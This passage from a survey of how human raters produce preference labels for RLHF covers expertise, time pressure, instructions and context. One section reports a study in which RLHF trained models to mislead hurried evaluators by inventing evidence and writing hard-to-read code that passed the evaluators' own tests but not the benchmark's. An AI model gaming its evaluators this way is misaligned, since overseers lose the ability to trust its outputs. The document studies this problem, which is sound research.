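In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to judge as particular experts do. Nine specialists in language technology or the IT industry had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a small number of each person's scores and tested whether it could predict that person's exact score on new proposals. It succeeded between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert, compared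 with 2% to 34% before this training.

Lin and colleagues also tried editing the model directly, using a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own stated criteria to the description made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. They suggest that much of the experts' judgment was tacit, or that the criteria were partly an afterthought, since the experts wrote them down after scoring. The editing method could also explain the result, because its designers built it for changing facts in a model. The test covered only nine experts and one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that experts can write out their standards for other raters to apply.

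### Disagreements about facts and about taste

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagreed. They selected pairs of responses where raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a strong preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, counting crowdworkers and experts together, and 24% of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Three of the researchers then classified the likely causes of disagreement in a sample of 50 pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair.

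| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the other causes involved refusals. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, raters disagreed about which of two refusals was better. This suggests that most disagreements come from differences in what people want in an answer, and that replacing crowdworkers with experts would not settle them. However, the share attributed to errors could be too low. If a pharmacist rejected an answer because of a drug interaction, a researcher reading the pair afterwards might notice only that one response was longer.

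Zhang and colleagues went further than most of the studies here by also training reward models on these data. HelpSteer2 raters score each response from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on their combined scores rated the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. The model therefore favored one response almost as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, and training on every individual label instead of the combined ones did not solve this problem. They did not train separate reward models on experts' and crowdworkers' ratings, so the experiment cannot show how the two models' scores would differ.

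Some judgments, such as whether a reply is dismissive, fall between fact and taste and can't be looked up. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that experts and crowdworkers could read the same reply in opposite ways in conversations about personal troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. This is a lenient test of disagreement, since it requires only one dissenter.

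When experts agree with each other more than with lay raters, they may share a standard that lay raters lack. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses on three qualities. On soothing, agreement between the two experts was 0.80, while agreement between the average lay and average expert ratings was 0.53. On endorsing, the figures were 0.40 and 0.41. The experts apparently had a common idea of what soothes people but not of what counts as endorsement. The sample is small, and the lay-expert figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because they use averages, which are steadier than single ratings.

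Non-experts can do well when the question is narrow. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled comments about immigrants by answering whether each comment referred to immigrants and what attitude it took to them. An independent expert answered the same questions for 120 comments and matched the crowd's majority on 88.3%. This is only one expert, but the agreement is much higher than between MultiPref's experts, whose agreement was close to a coin flip when they had to give an overall preference.

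An overall preference mixes judgments of fact with matters of taste. A pharmacist who prefers a warning about ibuprofen to a friendly yes may be responding to the bleeding risk, or may just like short answers. The pharmacist knows more than most users about bleeding risk but has no special claim to be right about how long an answer should be.

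## Raters working against the clock

Expertise can improve a label only if the rater has time to use it, and some raters, such as new recruits to OpenAI's summarization project, had to meet a minimum speed. A rater is speed-focused if their time limit, pay or quota rewards finishing quickly. The term describes working conditions, so it can apply to experts too.

In RLHF, hurried raters may supply the labels that train a reward model, or they may judge the finished policy and miss its faults. The main experiment here limited the time people had to judge the finished policy, so it is not evidence about hurried training labels.

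### Three minutes per answer, ten per program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks with known right answers to test whether RLHF makes a model better at them or only more convincing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

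In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, which had an average of 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers as evaluators, gave each ten practice items, and dropped those who did badly, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. They rewarded accuracy by paying $3 for a correct reading judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so only the time limit pushed evaluators to hurry. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each one.

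The researchers trained with three rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from judgments that people in an earlier study had made without a time limit. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

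| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, and the error rate is the share of their verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. This is called deceptive inflation in the theory of raters who see only part of what happened.

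An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers, but some of these errors were "unsure" responses to correct outputs, which counted as rejections. The increases were widespread, with error rates rising for 71% or 76% of the readers, depending on the reward, and for nine of the ten programmers.

On reading questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and consistently defended one answer. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. On programming problems, the trained model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on running tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to follow and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

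### How much of this was haste?

The experiment cannot show how much the time limit contributed to evaluators' mistakes, because every evaluator worked under the same limit for their task. An untimed group might have caught most of the false arguments or been fooled almost as often.

Hurried training labels cannot explain the reading result with the untimed reward. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with that reward and by 23.5 points with the one from Chatbot Arena. The two rewards differ in too many ways for the similar increases to mean much, but a model can evidently learn to mislead people from unhurried judgments.

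Missing information may matter more than time here. Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists the question, options, answer and argument as inputs to the untimed reward model, but not the passage. If that summary is complete, the reward model could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, however long the original raters had taken. But the trained model sometimes quoted real fragments of a passage, so the summary may be incomplete.

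The researchers built the programming reward to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, instead of collecting rewards from raters. The reward matched evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as evaluators matched one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49). Training a policy to pass simple tests will naturally make it better at passing them, so it is more informative that its wrong programs also passed tests that evaluators wrote later, which were not used in training.

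Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than before, so the flawed reward seems to have caused much of the earlier rise. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task, because training on correct answers did nothing to make the arguments persuasive, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

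More time would probably still have helped. Readers used their full three minutes whichever model they were judging, and programmers spent 558 of a possible 600 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the untrained model's. With twenty minutes, a reader could search the source for a quotation and find that it was invented, but might still miss a subtle mistake about cause and effect.

The researchers also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity, but it did not make up for the evaluators' errors. It did little better than chance on these programs, though it had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

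Both models had 7 billion parameters and are about three years old, so we can infer little about current assistants from the size of the effect. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot in three minutes.

### Close calls and missed differences

Suppose raters split 55–45 on a pair of responses. The two may be almost equally good, or one may be far better in a way that few raters had time to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, puts both possibilities into one formula:

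log-odds of choosing the better response = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better that response would seem to a rater who had considered everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a pull towards one response that has nothing to do with its quality, such as its position on the screen or its friendly tone. With invented values, the formula gives

| Comparison | Δ | β | η | Raters choosing the better response |
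|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal, full attention | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| Very different, full attention | 4 | 1 | 0 | 98% |
| Very different, little attention | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 55% |
| Very different, little attention, pull towards the worse response | 4 | 0.05 | −0.8 | 35% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the same small score gap from both 55% splits. In the last case, it learns the wrong order. With the same pull of −0.8, a rater paying full attention would still choose the better response 96% of the time. Haste therefore adds random error and also increases the influence of tone and layout on the label.

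Even without such a pull, inattentive raters must provide more labels to show which response is better. When attention is low, the information in each label grows with the square of β, which measures attention. Xing proves that, in the 55% case with little attention, keeping the chance of error to at most 5% takes at least 82 labels. If attention doubles, that lower bound falls to 21. So if raters doubled their attention by spending twice as long on each comparison, a developer could in principle reach the same confidence for about half the paid time. Whether doubling the time would double attention is an empirical question that Xing's model does not settle.

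Uneven attention can also put responses in the wrong order even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. About 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, perhaps because B and C are laid out alike and their differences are easy to spot. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted scores put B about 0.12 above A. The ranking again follows the Borda count, and B wins 64% of its comparisons on average while A wins only 60%. Here, this can happen even if the raters all have the same preferences, because one pair is easier to judge than the others.

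Collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix this. Xing proves that the labels alone cannot separate quality, attention and pull, because many combinations of the three produce the same percentages.

If a single score for each response explained all choices, the log-odds would add up, so A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C would equal A's advantage over C. Xing checked this on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes about 32 models. Departures from additivity made up 4.2% of the variation, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the departures were small, weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and could result from pooling votes from different people and prompts, without any lapse of attention.

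### What response times can reveal

A rater's response time may show how hard a comparison was when the label does not. Xing tested this on data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times carried some information about the size of the difference, while the choices showed almost nothing beyond which bar was closer. The most sensitive people responded about six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive.

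When people judged angles, everything relevant about the bars was on the screen, so a slow choice usually meant a close call. But a pharmacist judging answers about medicines who skims and misses the word "warfarin" may quickly and confidently choose the friendly answer that says yes. A method that treats fast choices as strong preferences would then give extra weight to the mistake.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is a method of that kind. It groups comparisons so that response times are comparable, for example by rater, because some people are slower than others. Within each group, it ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. A comparison alone in its group gets the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

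In simulations where response times reflected strength of preference, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match the ordinary method. Real response times from MultiPref did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because MultiPref's raters also had to record reasons and rate several qualities, which added time unrelated to preference. Ranking comparisons by how much the four raters agreed raised the score on the RewardBench 2 test by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary method. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

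A developer may also want to know which people pay attention in general. *Users as Annotators*, which proposed showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker one, models a user's choices as

P(choosing the stronger model's response) = 1/2 + a · (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1.

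The formula has the same problem as Xing's. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or barely attentive with μ at 1. The paper's remedy is to estimate μ separately, from a few dozen comparisons that engineers or language experts have labelled.

The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They discarded the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a policy with DPO on the remaining labels. Its win rate against the starting model rose by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four main tests. When both responses came from the same model, the method could not identify inattentive users and the gain disappeared.

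The simulated users chose answers either by a reward model's scores or at random. Real people in a hurry more often use shortcuts. If the stronger model also writes more fluently, the method will classify a rater who looks only at fluency as attentive. The method also gives each user a single level of attentiveness, but the paper acknowledges that people may read short answers carefully and skim long ones.

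### Pay, effort and strain

Paying raters for accuracy may not remedy haste. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a different labelling task, in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no clear difference. A larger bonus that more people could win might work, but the earlier crowdsourcing studies that Beck and colleagues review had mixed results on paying for performance. Higher fixed pay did not reliably improve labels in those studies either.

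The link between time and accuracy was just as unclear. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on both the tables they judged correctly and those they got wrong, and total time was almost unrelated to accuracy. After adjusting for demographics, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, the researchers found that slower participants were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so neither analysis shows what would happen if a developer gave everyone more time.

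The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding which emissions count, even though the rules were on the screen. More time might help someone find a swapped digit, but it probably wouldn't be enough for someone who doesn't understand the accounting rules.

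The amount of work each answer required also affected what people chose. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures overall and accepted more incorrect ones, but their accuracy hardly suffered because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Asking raters for a written reason only when they mark a response as unsafe could similarly lead them to approve more responses, since approving would be quicker.

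Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, which reported that people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Raters may similarly rely more on a confident response when they have little time to check it.

Ten tables are too few to show much about fatigue. Participants sped up, from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the rest, but they may have been learning the task.

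*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters who spend months under pressure, or who read a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This strain could come from the comparisons themselves or carry over from other jobs, such as labelling violent content for the same contractor.

Its illustrative figures show how a small effect could grow. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive response, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of that response. The resulting score gap is only 0.12, but with a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the supportive response by about 3.3. The shift is harder to measure when raters share a workplace. With a correlation of 0.1 among raters in groups of 200, a workforce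 of 1,000 provides as much information as about 48 independent people.

None of these figures was measured in preference raters, and the paper provides no direct evidence that such a change has happened. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Even if a model were unusually comforting on distressing topics, its developer might have wanted that. The most direct test would be to check whether a rater's preference for comforting responses grows with exposure to distressing material, but developers don't publish the records needed for this. A developer could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning comparable prompts to the start and end of raters' shifts.

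### Hurried experts and patient non-experts

A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between a few minutes of a pharmacist's time and a much longer session with someone who has no medical training. None of these experiments compares the two. Wen and colleagues tested people with relevant skills under tight time limits but didn't vary the skills or the limits. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers set their own pace, and no specialists did the same task.

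The experiment needs four groups, with pharmacists and laypeople each split at random between, say, twenty seconds and ten minutes per comparison. If it compared only hurried pharmacists with unhurried laypeople, any difference could come from knowledge, time or both. All four groups would judge the same pairs of responses with the same information, and some pairs would have a right answer that an independent reference could confirm. If extra time helped only the pharmacists, paying laypeople for it would waste money. Laypeople might close much of the gap if they could use the time to look up drug interactions, so the experiment would also have to set a rule on whether raters may consult outside sources.

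MultiPref could provide a rough first look, since it records which raters were experts and how long each rater took. But raters set their own pace and probably slowed down on harder pairs, so comparing slow crowdworkers with fast experts would mix the effect of time with the effect of difficulty.

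## Experiments that change the instructions

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their guidelines had taught InstructGPT to hedge, but they did not report testing this. Other researchers have run the kind of experiment that would test it, keeping the items fixed and changing the question. They worked mostly with photographs and tweets, and the models they trained were mostly classifiers, which sort items into categories. Their results are therefore better evidence about labels than about reward models.

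### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four codes for *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023): a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, an apartment building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

Balagopalan and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers whether certain features were present in a photograph or comment, without telling them about any rule. The researchers then applied a rule to the answers, counting a single yes as a violation, and called the resulting labels descriptive. A second group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The researchers called this group's labels normative. There were 2,000 items for each rule, and 20 people from each group labelled every item.

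The descriptive labels indicated violations more often under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by up to 8 points for clothing and comments.

Some of this gap could come from the way the researchers combined the answers. If people wrongly say yes to 5% of feature questions, asking three questions per item will lead to about 14% of harmless items being labelled as violations. But such mistakes should affect clear cases too, and the gap was wider on doubtful ones. For meals, the two groups' labels differed significantly on 38% of all photographs, and on 63% of those where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed. For comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%, no more than chance would produce at the significance level the researchers used.

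People who saw the rule also learned the setting, and a skirt may seem shorter when someone imagines it in an office. The experiment therefore included a third group who knew the setting but not the rule. Their labels still differed from the normative ones.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels found more violations than human judges did under all four codes.

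It is unclear how far this carries over to reward models, which learn from comparisons. If feature questions made raters equally harsh on every response, a reward model would not be affected, because only differences between scores matter. But if they made raters harsher on borderline responses, they could change which response is preferred. A developer who asks "Does this answer leave out a drug interaction?" and subtracts points for each yes may penalize answers that the same raters would not have called unsafe.

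### One standard or many views

Guidelines can set one standard for all raters to apply, which a company needs when it enforces a content policy, or they can invite raters to give their own views, which a researcher needs when studying what people find hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. The names "standard-fixing" and "view-inviting" are clearer here, because "descriptive" could be mistaken for a reference to feature questions.

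They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and all of them labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

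People told to apply criteria, but given only a short definition, disagreed as much as people asked for their opinion, and about the same tweets. A developer who asks for the more "helpful" response and adds a sentence of definition may likewise get personal views while believing that everyone applied a common standard.

Each approach has its costs. To fix a standard, someone has to know the subject well enough to write the guidelines, and has to decide whose view they will express. Raters then need time to learn them, and will fall back on their own judgment wherever the guidelines have a gap. Inviting views requires many more raters. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 posts. It also becomes hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, and a majority vote throws away the variety that the developer paid for. (Coyne's extension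 role calls for a fixed standard, while evidence about a community's views calls for an invitation.)

Examples may not replace detailed guidelines. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked crowdworkers who already knew the answer to mark the words that supported it in a film review or a question. Showing workers sample markings changed how much text they marked but did not make them agree more. Agreement rose on some of the material when workers had a precise test, which was to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

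### Exact rules, vague standards and pay

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) compared clearer instructions with higher pay. They asked 307 people to judge from 100 photographs whether building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users.

Some participants got exact rules: no steps, no doorstep above 2 cm, and a handrail on every ramp. Others got the same rules without the height limit or the handrail. The rest read only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. Accuracy was 85.6% with the exact rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the vague standard.

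Half the participants could also earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Beck and colleagues had found no clear benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. This bonus was larger and everyone offered it could earn it, but it raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%. People offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, whereas the exact rules added 15% compared with the vague standard. Leaving aside the cost of writing them, the rules were much more cost-effective than the bonus.

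However, one of the researchers had decided the correct answers by applying the exact rules. Someone in the vague-standard group who judged a gentle ramp usable without a handrail was marked wrong under a rule they had never seen. The 11-point advantage therefore shows how much better people reproduced a rule after reading it, not that they became better at recognizing an entrance a wheelchair user could manage.

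Laux and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they took the rules from German building guidance, and that differing interpretations are undesirable when judging accessibility. That is a fair defence of these particular rules, but labels from wheelchair users would have been a better test.

### The layout of the form

The arrangement of the questions can change the answers even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial, and three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets with each version.

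| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both options on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

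The single screen needed the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels of either kind. When people went through the whole set of tweets twice, they applied each label less often if it came in the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired by then.

They also trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the majority labels from the four split layouts agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74, on a scale like kappa's. The classifiers trained on those labels agreed with one another more, at 0.86 to 0.90, but agreed with the single-screen classifiers at only 0.68 to 0.75. The theory of pooled labels predicts roughly this pattern when labels contain both scattered errors and a shared bias. For hate speech, no layout's classifiers differed from the rest in this way.

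The difference barely showed in accuracy. On a test set combining all five layouts, the single-screen classifiers scored 0.772 for offensive language, and the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802.

Raters giving a preference label must choose one of two responses, so there is no overall share of "yes" answers for layout to raise or lower. Layout could still matter if, for instance, raters who have just scored both responses for tone give tone more weight in their overall choice. Kern and colleagues' experiment did not cover comparisons of this kind.

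### Changing the question behind a reward

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) examined how instructions to raters affect learned rewards. Raters compared short drives around a grid, and the researchers tried to influence which quality of a drive the raters based their choices on.

Most algorithms assume that people go by partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip:

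partial return = Σ r_t

Alternatively, people may go by regret, which measures how far each move fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward a driver could still collect from position s, and Q\*(s, a) is the most the driver could collect if the next move were a.

In a simplified grid, every move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point once, and reaching the goal adds 50. The car starts five moves from the goal, so a perfect driver would finish with 45. On path A, the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin on each. On path B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins.

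| | Path A: coins, away from the goal | Path B: no coins, towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −3 |
| Best reward still available afterwards | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (0 + 42) = 3 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Under both assumptions, the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the paths into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. About 95% of raters choose path A if they go by partial return, while about 95% choose path B if they go by regret.

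If raters choose B because the car is heading for the goal, an algorithm that wrongly assumes they chose by partial return will infer that three stretches of bare road are worth more than three coins. A car trained on the learned reward will then avoid coins, even though every rater may like them.

The researchers first taught all participants the true rewards, so that they could check the results. They then tried three ways of influencing people's choices:

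- showing each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it;
- teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, sometimes followed by choices on a different grid;
- changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

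They fitted a reward to each group's choices, worked out the best policy for that reward, and checked how often that policy was close to the best possible under the true rewards.

| Method | Target | People per group | Choices moved towards target? | Learned reward better than control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the figures | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
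| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new grid | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new grid | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing raters the figures worked best, but it requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. Changing the question takes almost no effort, and it seemed to improve the learned reward even though it barely changed raters' choices.

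Changes in people's choices did not reliably predict changes in the learned reward, at least in samples this small. Training people to use partial return made their choices match it more closely but produced a worse reward, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of identifying the true reward from such choices. On the new grid, training people to use regret barely changed their choices, but the learned reward was better.

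These results are tentative. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test. They also excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, mostly for failing to understand the task or pay attention, so the results come from a rather select group.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the grid with tunnels that sent the car to a random exit, the researchers asked another group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider where the car ended up as well as the rewards along the way. Instead, the question moved choices significantly towards regret.

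Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two assumptions are equivalent for a language model that writes one complete answer. The assumptions differ in longer exchanges. Suppose an assistant responds to the question about ibuprofen by asking whether the user takes any other medicines. It has not yet helped with the headache, so a rater asked about immediate outcomes might prefer an assistant that confidently said yes, while a rater asked about decision-making would probably prefer the one that checked first.

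### When there may be no preference to find

Clearer instructions can only help if raters have a preference to express, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. If raters interpret "helpful" differently, a developer can specify the intended meaning, but a clearer definition will not help a rater who has no opinion about the response.

They looked for such cases by comparing ratings that the same person gave to identical or very similar items in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

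In 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses, the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hello" and its stock reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed one on the spot. For example, one person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These are their interpretations of cases they selected for inconsistency, so the counts don't show how many labels in general lack a real preference behind them.

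The overall rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. For PRISM, the paper's main results put it at 20% of similar pairs, but an appendix puts it at 55% with the same similarity threshold. The paper does not explain the difference.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Across seven pairs of similar prompts, 36% of the 673 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to be rated as more harmful, so a gap could be reasonable. The other three pairs are a better test of consistency because the researchers considered their prompts equivalent. For those, 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

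Random ratings of greetings are unlikely to do a reward model much harm, because comparisons between two greetings would split about evenly and the model would learn that neither is much better. The reactor example is more worrying. If raters in general respond to technical phrasing, a model could learn to treat the same dangerous request differently depending on its wording.

In PluriHarms, 18.6% of majority verdicts changed after the researchers filtered out inconsistent raters, but the significance of that figure depends on how they identified those raters. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided that by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. In the simulation they describe, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, either from all the raters or from only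 the more consistent half, and took the majority on whether the prompt scored above 50. This filter removes half the raters, so it is much more drastic than removing a few careless ones. In the appendix, they also report that 17 prompts changed with only the consistent half and 11 with only the inconsistent half, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

Careful judgment can score as inconsistency on this measure. A person who rates everything about self-harm at 95 and everything about privacy at 20 scores as very consistent. Someone who distinguishes a request for prevention advice from a request for a method will give varying ratings within the self-harm theme, and may fall into the half that the filter removes.

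The filter probably removes both noise and people with a different view. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter is unlikely to have mainly excluded one recognizable group. But the less consistent half rated prompts as less harmful on average, and removing them made the majority judgment stricter. That change is a correction if they were answering carelessly, but if they were weighing each request on its details, the developer has unintentionally discarded a more lenient standard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

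Asking people to rate some items twice would avoid this problem, because a careful rater has no reason to give the same item two very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making repeats 5–8% of each person's work, with at least 20 other items in between. By their estimate, a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

### Agreement on a mistaken rule

Precise guidelines can increase agreement between raters while making their labels worse. Suppose a developer finds its assistant too cautious and tells raters to choose the most direct response and give no credit for warnings the user did not request. This rule is sensible for most questions, but it could lead raters to prefer a response that omits a drug interaction warning needed by a user who takes warfarin.

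Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of raters chose the warning about ibuprofen before the rule and 5% choose it afterwards. The chance that two raters agree rises from 52% to about 90%. The reward model's score gap goes from 0.41 in favour of the warning to 2.94 against it. If the developer judges its labels by agreement between raters, the new guidelines will look very successful. Testing the raters against the developer's own labels would not reveal the problem either if its staff follow the same rule when they label.

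A written rule is at least easier to find and correct than a misconception that raters share. Röttger and colleagues list this openness as one advantage of setting a fixed standard, because outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. The developer could also have a few pharmacists judge some of the same pairs without the rule, then examine every pair where they disagree with the raters who followed it.

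## Experiments that change what raters can see

Guidelines can't make up for a message that the rater never sees. Even a careful pharmacist might choose the friendly "yes" after seeing only the question about ibuprofen. Professional translators did change their preferences when they saw whole articles. Other researchers have varied whether raters see earlier messages, facts about the user, the outcome of the advice, or evidence for a claim.

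### How much of a conversation to show

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took responses from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Every crowdworker saw a response and the message it answered, plus zero, three or seven earlier messages. Three people in each condition judged whether the recommendation was relevant to the request, and three rated its usefulness on a three-point scale. Those rating usefulness also saw the user's next message.

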